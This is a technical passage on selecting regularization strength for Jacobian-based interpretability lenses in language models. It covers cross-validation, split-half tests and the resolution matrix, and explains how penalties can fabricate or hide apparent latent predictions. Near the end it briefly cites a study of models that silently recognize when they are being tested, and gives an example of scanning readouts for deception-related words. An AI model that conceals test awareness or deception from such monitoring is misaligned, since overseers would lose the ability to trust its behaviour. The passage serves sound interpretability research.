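Regularizing W or a finished J requires choosing a value of λ. Every rule for choosing it relies on some measured quantity, such as the error on new text. The right quantity is usually obvious in ordinary regression but not for a readout, where two reasonable quantities can lead to opposite choices.

### The standard rules, applied to W

In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into k groups, often five or ten. For each candidate λ, they fit W on all but one group, measure the squared prediction error on the remaining group, and repeat until each group has been held out once. They then choose the λ with the smallest average error. This method suits W because W is meant to predict y.

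If each group contains a single pair (h, y), ridge regression offers a shortcut that avoids refitting. Let eᵢ be the ordinary residual for pair i, and let sᵢ be the pair's leverage, which measures how strongly its own y affects its fitted value. Without pair i in the fit, its residual would be eᵢ/(1 − sᵢ). Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces every sᵢ with the average leverage. For n pairs, with ŷᵢ as the fitted value, it chooses the λ that minimizes

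GCV(λ) = (1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / (1 − df(λ)/n)²

df(λ) = Σ τᵢ² / (τᵢ² + λ)

Here df is the effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the ridge filter factors. An unpenalized intercept adds 1. In the earlier example with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, a λ of 0.1 gives filter factors of 0.999, 0.909 and 0.091. These sum to 2.0, so the fit has about as much freedom as an unpenalized fit with two directions.

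GCV assumes that the errors of different pairs are independent, which isn't true of tokens in the same passage. In the extreme case, each of 1,000 passages would contain 128 identical pairs, one per token. The formula would use n = 128,000, although the sample has only 1,000 distinct pairs. With 800 effective degrees of freedom, it would increase the fitting error by about 1 percent, when it should multiply it by 25. GCV would therefore choose far too weak a penalty. Cross-validation avoids this problem if it leaves out whole passages.

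The discrepancy principle, which Vladimir Morozov proposed in the 1960s, picks the largest λ at which the solution still fits the data to within the known noise. There is no suitable noise level for fitting W, because the model is deterministic and y contains no measurement error apart from rounding. The error in W's fit to y comes from curvature and the influence of other positions, so no linear map will fit y to within rounding error, whatever the penalty.

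The L-curve method doesn't require knowing the noise level. It plots the misfit against the size of the solution for many values of λ, both on logarithmic scales. The curve is often L-shaped, and the method picks the λ at the corner, where a weaker penalty would enlarge the solution without improving the fit much. But if the singular values decline gradually, there may be no clear corner, and the λ at the corner may not approach the best λ as the amount of data grows. Cross-validation is the better choice for W because it measures prediction error directly.

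The discrepancy principle is more useful for edits that invert a relation map. The data are then the desired change in the final state, y′ − y, and a researcher can estimate their noise by recording both states under several paraphrases of the prompt. In the earlier example with gains of 10, 1 and 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the third component turned the edit into (0.1, 1, 5). If the researcher knows the noise has size 0.05, the principle gives a λ of about 0.008, and the edit becomes (0.10, 0.99, 0.06), which is close to the correct edit of (0.1, 1, 0).

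### Why the rules don't carry over to J

Backpropagation computes J without fitting it to pairs of h and y, so J has no fitted residual and no effective degrees of freedom. A researcher could still choose the λ that minimizes the prediction error of Jh on new text, but this would favor penalties that pull J towards W, the linear map with the smallest such error. Part of W reflects the effects of other positions rather than of h, and these penalties would pull J towards those effects too.

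The L-curve also fails for the blend M = (J + λI)/(1 + λ). With w = λ/(1 + λ), the distance from M to J is w‖J − I‖, and the distance from M to the identity is (1 − w)‖J − I‖. On logarithmic scales, changing ‖J − I‖ shifts the curve without changing its shape. The bend therefore falls at the same λ for every J, however noisy, and can't be used to choose λ.

### Comparing a shrunken half with a raw half

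A substitute for cross-validation treats the Jacobians of individual prompts as the data. Split the prompts into two groups and average each, which gives J_A = J + N_A and J_B = J + N_B, where N_A and N_B are independent sampling errors that average to zero. Apply the penalty to J_A only, and call the result R. Then compare R with the raw J_B:

‖R − J_B‖² = ‖R − J‖² − 2⟨R − J, N_B⟩ + ‖N_B‖²

The angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. R depends only on the first group, so it is independent of N_B, and the middle term is zero on average. This leaves

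E‖R − J_B‖² = E‖R − J‖² + E‖N_B‖²

The left side is the expected value of a quantity researchers can measure. The first term on the right is the true error of the shrunken matrix, which nobody can measure directly. The last term doesn't depend on λ, so the λ that minimizes the left side also minimizes the true error. The argument also holds for blending with the identity or cutting off small singular values, because it doesn't depend on how the penalty turns J_A into R.

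Scores here are in units where the squared distance from the true J to the identity is 1. With the noise estimated earlier for the Olmo 3 7B Jacobians from 25 documents, the expected score would be 0.0260 without a penalty, 0.0258 with the best blend and 0.27 with λ = 1, so the test would clearly reject λ = 1.

The second matrix must be left unshrunk. If a researcher shrinks the matrices from both halves of the data and looks for the λ that makes them agree best, the best value is always infinite, because an infinite penalty makes both matrices equal to the same target.

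The chosen λ also has to be adjusted before use, because the test averages over only half the prompts. Averaging over all of them halves the squared noise. For the blend with the identity, the best λ is proportional to the squared noise, so it also halves. A cutoff for singular values is proportional to the size of the noise, so it falls by a factor of √2.

Replacing ‖E‖² with trace(E Σ Eᵀ) for each error matrix E, as in the earlier comparison of J and W, gives more weight to the directions that matter for typical readouts. The middle term still vanishes if Σ comes from separate text.

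### Why the split has to follow prompts

The argument fails if positions from the same prompt are in different groups. These positions share a context, and the slopes at neighboring positions include effects on many of the same later tokens. N_A and N_B would then be correlated, so the middle term would no longer average to zero.

The blend with the identity shows the damage exactly. As before, let N be the expected squared noise in one half and D the squared distance from J to the identity. The correct weight on the identity is N/(N + D). If the two errors have correlation r, the average of ⟨N_A, N_B⟩ is rN, and the weight that minimizes the score becomes

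w = (1 − r) N/(N + D)

When the noise in the two halves has a correlation of 0.9, the test gives only a tenth of the correct shrinkage, because noise shared by both halves looks like signal. Near-duplicate documents cause the same problem and should go into the same group.

Splitting by prompt is easy because the recipe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* already produces one matrix per prompt at each layer. The test needs only two running averages per layer, one for each half of the prompts, so anyone who publishes a lens could publish both with little extra work. Storing every prompt's matrix instead would take about 2 terabytes at 32-bit precision for a thousand prompts and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

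A random split can't detect errors that both halves share from using the same kind of text. According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese produce words in different languages for the same hidden state. Lenses fitted on two halves of an English corpus would agree closely, so comparing them would not reveal this problem. The paper addresses it by decomposing the unembedding matrix into features without using any text. The same feature dominated under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts, so the lenses seem to differ mostly in which language's words they display. A researcher could also shrink the English Jacobian and compare it with the Chinese one. The derivation still holds, but the test then selects the penalty that brings the English Jacobian closest to the Chinese average.

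### A better matrix may not give better words

The split-half test evaluates the matrix J, but the size of an error in J does not determine how much the word lists change. Doubling J changes every entry by 100 percent but leaves every list the same, because the normalization cancels the common factor. But if "Mars" scores 5.1 and "Venus" scores 5.0, an error of 0.2 in one score can reverse their order.

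Comparing lists of words instead of matrices doesn't solve this. The ranking is not a linear function of J, so noise in the second half no longer contributes the same amount for every λ. It may bias the choice of λ, for example by adding the same common words to many of the lists.

The test also assumes that J is the right matrix to estimate. Another matrix may work better for recovering intermediate concepts or finding directions with causal effects, but only a test of that specific goal can show whether it does.

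### Three lenses under four criteria

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on several criteria. They assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order-of-operations arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that a single token can express. They chose one position per prompt in advance and looked for the concept there.

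A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept appears among its top k words at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. To get one number per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. For a single concept whose best rank across layers is r, this area is

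1 − log r / log K

where K is the largest k in the plot. If K is 1,000, a best rank of 1 scores 1, a rank of 10 scores 0.67 and a rank of 100 scores 0.33. Moving a concept from rank 2 to rank 1 therefore counts as much as moving it from 100 to 50. The measure also takes the best of all layers, so a penalty that spoils the list at most layers loses nothing if one layer still shows the concept.

The evaluation used two causal tests. The ablation test removes the activation's component along the lens's direction for the concept and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after. The swap test counts how often the model's top answer changes to the one that the swapped-in concept implies.

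The fourth criterion was agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, for which they measured divergence, entropy and how often the top token matched.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovery of intermediate concepts | J-lens best on all six sets; its lead over the logit lens is modest on multi-step questions and associations and substantial on the other four |
| Ablation | J-lens directions have about twice the effect of the others on multi-step questions |
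| Swaps | J-lens succeeds substantially more often, on three sizes of model |
| Agreement with the next token | Tuned lens best at every depth; J-lens worse than the logit lens through most of the network |

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor agreement as "a feature rather than a defect", since the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal or drive the computation. The other criteria support this view, although the J-lens's designers also chose them. The swap test is the most demanding of the four because it requires a specific new answer. The ablation test is easier to pass because removing any direction with a large component can disturb the output, even if that direction doesn't represent the concept.

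Other researchers have reproduced parts of the comparison on open models. *The Jacobian lens* reran the six prompt sets on a small Qwen model, and the J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all of them, with 0.781 against 0.432 on the typo set. The rerun did not test causal effects or the tuned lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

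These results don't contradict *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. That work ranked lenses by how well they predicted the model's tokens, and the J-lens also does badly by this criterion on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-2 result doesn't show how well the lens recovers intermediate concepts in that model.

Even among variants of the J-lens, the best choice can depend on the criterion. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that holding attention patterns fixed during the backward pass could increase the directions' causal effect, while taking slopes at the second-to-last layer was slightly better at recovering concepts. The best settings also depend on the model. Leaving out the first several positions of each sequence gave no meaningful improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but leaving out the first 32 on GPT-2 small improved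 the average early-layer rank about twentyfold.

### What happens if λ is tuned on the output

Output agreement is the easiest criterion to use because it needs no labeled concepts. It can be measured on any text by comparing the readout with the model's own prediction. It is also the right criterion for some purposes, such as seeing the best prediction that an intermediate state allows when the last layers are skipped, which the software documentation *Tuned Lens* gives as the goal. Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

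Tuning on output agreement can select the wrong penalty for an investigator looking for intermediate concepts. Suppose that on the Mars prompt, J gives "Mars" a score of 5 and "red" a score of 3, while W gives them 2 and 6. Suppose also that the penalty pulls J towards W, so that the readout uses (1 − w)J + wW. Leaving normalization aside, "Mars" then scores 5 − 3w and "red" scores 3 + 3w. "Red" overtakes "Mars" at w = 1/3, and its lead grows until w = 1. Since the model answers "red", tuning on output agreement would select w = 1, where the intermediate concept, "Mars", gets its lowest score.

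A penalty that pulls towards the identity has a less predictable effect, because the logit lens, which uses the identity in place of the Jacobian, recovers some intermediate concepts in the upper layers. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that J + λI improved next-token prediction on GPT-2 medium, but that is no reason to use the same λ for reading concepts.

Testing other criteria takes little extra compute, because changing λ requires no new backward passes. A researcher can score 20 values of λ on recovery, ablation and swaps using only forward passes. Reporting all the curves would show whether one λ does well on every criterion or whether improving the score on one lowers the score on another.

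### Tuning on known concepts

If the goal is to recover concepts, it seems natural to choose λ on prompts with known answers, though the lens may then work better on those prompts than on others. A sweep over one number can't fit individual answers the way a large model can, but it can select a value that suits one type of prompt or that scored best by chance.

Tuning on only one type of prompt can lead to a poor choice of setting. In Yan and colleagues' energy-filtering results, including only pairs at different positions gave the best score on two-step questions but the worst across all tasks.

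When many variants are compared on few prompts, the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose five variants are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will on average be 0.035 above the true value. With 20 variants, the average excess is 0.056. Neighboring values of λ produce similar lists, so their errors are not independent and the excess is smaller, but not zero.

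Developers already select lenses this way. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of published lenses, includes R-lenses for two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that were chosen in sweeps over several variants because they gave the best readouts. The chosen variants quadruple the gradient through the expert that processes every token. The lens for a third such model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, uses the original rules. The R-lens's largest gain over the J-lens was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the sweep and the comparison used the same prompts, part of that gain comes from selection. The same caution applies to the fitted weights of the J++ lens.

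A 2009 neuroscience study scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Other brain studies reported inflated correlations because their analyses were not independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) recalls the salmon study and argues that interpretability methods are statistical estimators too, so researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives.

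The usual safeguard is to choose λ on some prompts and report the score on others. With several types of prompt, a researcher can also hold out a whole type. For the six sets of Gurnee and colleagues, this means choosing λ on five sets, scoring the lens on the sixth, and repeating the process for each set. If the penalty also improves recovery on the held-out types, the improvement probably doesn't depend on the format of one set. If the chosen λ changes a lot between rounds, no single value suits every kind of concept.

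The same work also provides new types of test. When a prompt asks Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens shows "halfway" and "done", although neither word appears in the prompt or the output. In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to keep a concept such as "orange" in mind, and the word appeared in the readout. The experimenter chooses the concept in such a test, so it is easy to create many new items that were not used in tuning.

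The benchmark WorkspaceBench (2026) is named after the global workspace, Gurnee and colleagues' term for a small set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with. mischief recommends the benchmark's list of desiderata as a guide to the tasks that lenses should do well on. A common benchmark makes it harder for developers to favor their own lens by choosing prompts that suit it. But the benchmark is a fixed set, so if many developers tune on it, its scores will overstate how well their lenses work on new prompts. A developer who chooses λ with WorkspaceBench should tune on some of its tasks and report scores on the others.

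Even a score on held-out prompts needs a baseline. Méloux and colleagues note that several kinds of interpretability method produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Running the whole procedure on such a network, including the search over λ, would show how high a score the lens and the search can produce when the network has learned nothing. The public Jacobians for Olmo 3 7B include those of an untrained checkpoint.

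## Can a penalty create or hide an apparent latent prediction?

A latent prediction is a word that, according to a readout, the model is computing or is disposed to say at an intermediate layer. A penalty can create an apparent prediction by ranking a word highly when the activation does little to support it. It can also hide a prediction by lowering the rank of a word that the activation does support. A readout with a good average score can still make either error on a particular prompt. For ridge regression, both errors follow from a single matrix.

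### How ridge mixes concepts

The ridge map is W_λ = C(Σ + λI)⁻¹. Since C = WΣ, it equals

W_λ = WR, with R = Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹

Reading h with the ridge map is therefore the same as reading Rh with the unpenalized map W. Geophysicists call R the resolution matrix and use it to judge images of the ground reconstructed from measurements. *Properties of the Resolution Matrix in Generalized Least Squares* (Menke, 2022) defines it as the regularized inverse times the matrix being inverted, so a perfect inverse would give R = I. Debski's lecture slides, *Inverse Theory* (2021), show that R differs from the identity when the data leave some components undetermined and the fit needs a penalty.

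R multiplies the component of h along each singular direction of Σ by that direction's filter factor. A concept usually has components along many of these directions. If R keeps some and removes others, what remains may resemble a different concept.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates with mean zero and variances of 100 and 0.01. If the true map is the identity and λ = 1, the filter factors are 0.990 and 0.0099. Suppose also that the first coordinate indicates that the text is about a planet, and the second distinguishes Mars from Venus. The activation h = (0.71, 0.71) lies along the "Mars" direction, and R maps it to (0.70, 0.007). Each word's score is the inner product of its direction with this vector, up to a common scale set by the normalization.

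| Word | Direction | Score without penalty | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mars" | (1, 1)/√2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "planet" | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "Venus" | (1, −1)/√2 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

With the penalty, "planet" ranks first and "Venus" scores nearly the same as "Mars". A reader might conclude that the model has computed the category but not yet which of the two planets to predict, although the activation contains no evidence for Venus.

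The penalty adds about 0.02 to the mean squared error, compared with a total variance of 100, so measuring prediction error would not reveal the problem. The increase is so small because activations like this one, whose second coordinate is seven standard deviations from its mean, are rare.

The same penalty can also remove a false word. Suppose sampling noise makes the covariance along the second direction too large by 0.05, making the estimated gain there 6 instead of 1. For the activation (1, −0.2), the correct scores are 1.00 for "planet" and 0.85 for "Venus". Without a penalty, the noisy map gives "Venus" 1.56 and ranks it first, whereas ridge with λ = 1 ranks "planet" first. The list of words alone doesn't show whether the penalty has helped, as it does here, or harmed, as in the other case.

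If the penalty pulls towards the identity, the map becomes WR + (I − R), so the logit lens supplies whatever R removes. Suppose the later layers erase the second coordinate, so that "Mars" and "Venus" should both score 0.50 on the original activation, behind "planet" at 0.71. The identity target instead gives "Mars" a score of 1.00 and "Venus" almost zero, creating a specific prediction from information that the later layers erase.

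Truncating J also gives a resolution matrix. If the columns of V_k are the k input directions kept, the truncated map is J V_k V_kᵀ, so R = V_k V_kᵀ, and its filter factors are all 1 or 0.

*How to track your tangent space* traces much of the J-lens's explanatory power to slopes that point off the surface of natural activations. Ridge hides these off-surface effects if they lie along directions in which activations vary little across the whole surface. If activations are instead spread evenly over a sphere, the direction off the surface differs from point to point and the variance is the same in every direction, so ridge shrinks all directions equally and leaves the list unchanged.

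### A very strong penalty still produces words

As λ grows, (Σ + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ. Debski gives the general limit, in which the estimate approaches the shrinkage target plus a correction from the data proportional to 1/λ. For a target of zero, the ridge map approaches C/λ. The prediction a reader sees then depends on the intercept.

With a free intercept, the readout gives the same list for every input and every layer. The list comes from the average final-layer state ȳ, which is the same whichever layer h comes from. A reader scrolling through the layers could mistake this constant list for a thought that persists through the network.

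As the penalty λ grows, a map without an intercept shrinks towards zero, but the normalization cancels the factor 1/λ and restores the vector to its usual size. The list then depends on the direction of Ch, or WΣh, which weights each component of h by its variance. In the example above, the scores of "planet", "Mars" and "Venus" approach the ratio 1 : 0.7072 : 0.7070, so the second coordinate has almost no influence. An outlier coordinate with 1,900 times the usual variance would get 1,900 times the usual weight. The predictions in the list look no less confident than before, even though they now depend almost entirely on the high-variance directions.

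These formulas assume that the fit subtracts the means. If it doesn't, the limit also contains ȳ multiplied by the inner product of μ and h. When μ is large, the average output can reappear even without an intercept.

With the identity as the target, the logit lens returns, which is a poor fallback in early layers.

A readout's fitted constant can also be mistaken for a strategy of the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, and that later layers usually overturn these predictions. It interprets the early predictions as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. But a readout whose constant favors common words would produce the same pattern if early activations contributed little, as happens with the tuned lens in Sonnet 4.5. Decoding the constant by itself would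 help separate the two explanations. If it gives the same common words, their appearance in the readout is not evidence that the model is guessing.

### How nine filler words beat the logit lens

In the GPT-2 replication, a penalty produced a misleading success. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. The token's median rank under the J-lens improved to between about 5 and 38 in the last two layers, while its median rank under the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead from layer 9, by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance.

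The replication then set the smaller entries of J to zero. This amounts to a penalty, because it minimizes

‖M − J‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in M)

An entry of J remains if its square is greater than λ. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so J has 589,824 entries. With only the largest 1 percent (about 5,900) left, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers.

The top-ranked tokens showed that the advantage was spurious. The top five contained only generic filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 held-out prompts. The entries that survived the penalty traced to two of the three outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel documented in GPT-2.

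A short calculation suggests why the lists were so repetitive. Suppose the surviving entries lie in the columns of J for two input coordinates, a and b. The readout then decodes

Mh = h_a m_a + h_b m_b

where m_a and m_b are fixed vectors. Apart from sign, only the ratio of h_a to h_b affects the list. Outlier coordinates tend to hold nearly the same values on every input, so this ratio hardly changes. If the entries lie in two output rows instead, two numbers still determine the whole list.

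A readout can get a good median rank even if it produces nearly the same list of tokens for every prompt. For example, suppose the next token is one of the 40 most common tokens on 60 percent of prompts. A fixed list with those 40 at the top would give the next token a median rank of 40 or better without using the activation.

GPT-2's final normalization also favors common words, through the fixed vector described earlier. The J-lens still did worse at all 11 layers without that vector.

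Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, normalize with Γz/r(z), which adds no such vector, so this artifact can't arise in them. However, the J-lens's own constant term, Jμ, can have a similar effect.

The largest genuine improvement in the replication came from leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence when fitting J, though the J-lens still lost at every layer. Opening positions often act as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. *Anthropic's J-Lens* excludes the first 16 for this reason, but on GPT-2 small the average early-layer rank is almost five times worse with 16 excluded than with 32. Including the abnormal positions hid words that the rest of the text supported. A penalty on the finished J could not selectively remove the effect of these positions, because averaging had already mixed their slopes with those of the other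 positions.

### Are the early layers empty, or does the lens fail there?

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens gives mostly uninterpretable lists, and Barez and colleagues describe its early readouts in general as noisy. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain little that could be put into words or the J-lens fails to read what they contain. If the layers contain little, any sensible words that appear when a penalty is added are artifacts of the penalty. If the J-lens is failing, a better estimator should reveal words that it misses.

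Several measurements show a boundary at about 38 percent of the model's depth. In earlier layers, no words stand out in the J-lens scores, the top word rarely stays the same from one position to the next, and J-lens vectors reconstruct activations no better than random vectors. All these measurements use the J-lens, so a lens that failed in early layers would give the same results.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore includes a test that doesn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took 40 sentences that mention a country, such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit it, and replaced the input vector of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They used 16 pairs of countries and gradually varied the mixture from one country to the other. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line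 between the activations for the two unmixed countries.

In early layers, the activation moved along this line roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one end as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to the other. This is good evidence that the boundary reflects a change in the model and isn't only a property of the lens.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the early layers are empty. An activation that moves smoothly from one country to another contains information about both. The J-lens detected some of this information in unmixed inputs, where the country's name began to appear after the first few layers. Mixed inputs gave readable names only from about layer 38. The experiment suggests that the model settles on one interpretation at the boundary, but earlier layers could still contain readable content.

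The early noise is also unlikely to come from using too little text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fits lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, with between 1 and 1,000 prompts. A single prompt is enough to show the broad distinction between early and late layers, and the early block becomes clearer with more prompts. More text should have weakened the block if it came from sampling noise, so this result better fits Yan and colleagues' explanation that the noise comes from bias.

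The strongest evidence that the J-lens hides content comes from the R-lens, which modifies the backward pass and finds many concepts at earlier layers. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never shows it at that position. In a prompt that briefly mentions Albert Einstein, the R-lens shows "physicists" among the top ten at about layers 6 to 17, and the J-lens doesn't. According to the R-lens paper, the early layers clearly do contain content for a lens to find.

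Evidence from the open models tested suggests that the J-lens misses at least some concepts present in early layers. Classifiers could also identify related concepts in early activations, so the words the R-lens finds there are unlikely to all be artifacts.

The causal evidence is less specific to the early layers. Removing R-lens directions from the first half of the network lowered accuracy on most of the models. But the first half extends past the boundary at 38 percent, so the effect could come from the layers between 38 and 50 percent. Repeating the test on only the first third would address the dispute more directly.

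Many early R-lens words only describe the current token or a close neighbor, such as "fifth" after the word "fourth". A map close to the identity can also display the input token, so these words are weaker evidence than "Japan" at the word "sushi". Gurnee and colleagues' larger claim is about concepts that many later computations can use for different purposes. The R-lens tests don't show whether early concepts have that role, or whether Sonnet 4.5 has readable early content that the J-lens misses.

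Adding the identity to J is unlikely to recover this content, because it would blend in the logit lens, whose early-layer readouts on Sonnet 4.5 are also noisy. If the early-layer word lists became more coherent after this change, that alone would not show that the new words come from the activation.

### Checks against artifacts

The cheapest check is to show the readout for the whole range of λ instead of one chosen value. Tan and Fox recommend looking at the family of solutions, and point out that a single decomposition makes this inexpensive. For ridge regression, write Σ = QTQᵀ, where Q holds the singular directions and T their variances. Then

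W_λ h = CQ(T + λI)⁻¹Qᵀh

and a new λ changes only the diagonal matrix in the middle. In the "Mars" example, "planet" overtakes "Mars" at λ = 0.014. A reader who sees only the list at λ = 1 can't know that a much weaker penalty would have put a different word first.

How a word's ranking changes with λ can suggest where the word comes from. A word that rises on every prompt as λ grows probably comes from the intercept or from a few high-variance directions. A word that disappears under even a very weak penalty depends on poorly determined directions, so it could be noise or a rare concept. Comparing fits on two halves of the text can help distinguish these cases.

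Showing more lists also gives an investigator more chances to find a suspicious word by accident. Suppose 20 words would count as signs of deception, and each list contains ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With 30 layers, 50 positions and ten values of λ, there are 15,000 lists, and on average about 60 would contain one of the 20 words by chance. Real lists are not random or independent, but the calculation shows why an investigator should choose the layer, position and λ before looking for a particular word.

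*U-Space* does this for the layer by always reading at two-thirds of the depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has recognized a test, averages over layers 24 to 58 of 63. It takes this range from published results on Sonnet 4.5, so the choice doesn't depend on its own labels. But it also evaluates 22 readouts at 11 points each, and the best of the 242 combinations will look better than it is unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

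Some of those readouts subtract the score of a control group of words from the score of words about evaluation. This removes any effect that raises both groups equally, but not a constant that favors the evaluation words. A researcher can remove that constant by subtracting each word's average score on unrelated prompts.

Another control breaks the connection between the activation and the output. For a regression map, a researcher can pair each h with a y from a different passage and refit with the same λ. The true covariance between h and y is then zero, so any words the new map produces come from the intercept or sampling noise. J has no such pairs to shuffle, but a researcher can decode activations from unrelated prompts and discard words that appear just as often for those prompts.

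An untrained model is another control, as mentioned earlier, but it may not reproduce the uneven spectrum that makes penalties risky. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measures how far the Jacobians of GPT-2 models are from orthogonal, using

δ = ‖JᵀJ/‖J‖² − I/d‖

where ‖·‖² again denotes the sum of squared entries. If all d singular values are equal, δ is zero. In general, δ² equals 1/P − 1/d, where P is the participation ratio defined earlier. Trained models have values of δ 5 to 12 times as large as those at random initialization, so their singular values are much less even. A useful additional control would keep the trained J's singular values and output directions but rotate its input directions at random. If the penalized lens still gives plausible words, they don't depend on what the trained network reads from the activation.

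Changing the final normalization or unembedding can also change the list of words the lens produces, even if the activation stays the same. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses one J-lens, fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B with 616 sequences, to read four versions of the model from different stages of training. Since it doesn't refit the lens for each version, it checks how strongly the choice of decoder affects the word ranks. Other comparisons between model versions need the same check before a new word can be attributed to a change in activations.

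We can test whether a penalty hides a latent prediction by adding a known concept to an activation and checking whether the readout detects it. In the two-coordinate example, we start with a pure "planet" activation, (1, 0), and gradually increase the second coordinate. "Mars" ranks first once that coordinate exceeds 0.41 without a penalty, but only once it exceeds 41 with λ = 1. Reporting this threshold for a range of concepts would show how strong each one must be for the penalized readout to detect it.

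The planted vector should come from a source other than the lens under test, because a lens will usually detect its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues build independent concept vectors by recording the model's activation when it is prompted to talk about a concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens vectors typically explains only 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's variance. A readout may therefore miss much of the planted vector even without a penalty, so the test should compare several values of λ, including zero.

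A prompt can also introduce a concept. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, told the model to keep "orange" in mind. Without such an instruction, the concept almost never appeared in the readout, which is some evidence that false positives are rare. But instructions to ignore the concept also made it appear in some trials, and just mentioning it could have almost as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. The readout can therefore detect a concept, but the model may not be deliberately using it.

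Counting the distinct words the readout ranks first across prompts would have exposed the GPT-2 artifact immediately. The natural baseline is the number of distinct next tokens the model itself predicts on the same prompts. A much lower count suggests that the readout is close to constant, although prompts on a single topic could also lower it. A high count is only weak evidence that the readout works, because noise can put a different irrelevant word first each time.

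*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* emphasizes that a J-lens readout isn't evidence that the model uses the information, so causal relevance needs a separate test. A penalty can make the usual ablation test misleading. In the example, the ridge directions for "Mars" and "Venus" are (0.70, 0.007) and (0.70, −0.007). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, so ablating either one mainly removes the information that the text is about a planet. A large change in the output wouldn't show that the model was using "Mars".

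Removing the directions for related words, and random directions of the same size, would reveal this problem. Swapping "Mars" for "Venus" is more specific, because the difference between their directions lies entirely along the second coordinate. But that difference is only 2 percent as long as either direction vector, so even small errors in the two directions could make the swap fail.

Anyone who publishes a ridge readout should report R, or publish Σ and λ so that others can compute it. The Groundwater Project's *Quantification of Inversion Quality* recommends R for identifying likely artifacts and poorly resolved regions in images of the ground. R often takes too much computation for these images, especially in three dimensions. But for a language model with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has only about 17 million entries, and the decomposition used to vary λ also gives R.

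A full matrix of that size is hard to read, so it would help to have a summary for each word, which could be the cosine similarity between the word's direction with and without the penalty. In the example, this similarity is almost exactly 1 for "planet" but 0.71 for "Mars", which suggests that the penalized readout no longer measures "Mars" alone. Comparing the directions of different words also helps. The penalty raises the similarity between "Mars" and "Venus" from 0 to 0.9998. However, R depends only on Σ and λ, so it can't be used to detect sampling errors in C or effects wrongly attributed to h in W. The readout can still rank the wrong word first even when R is close to the identity.
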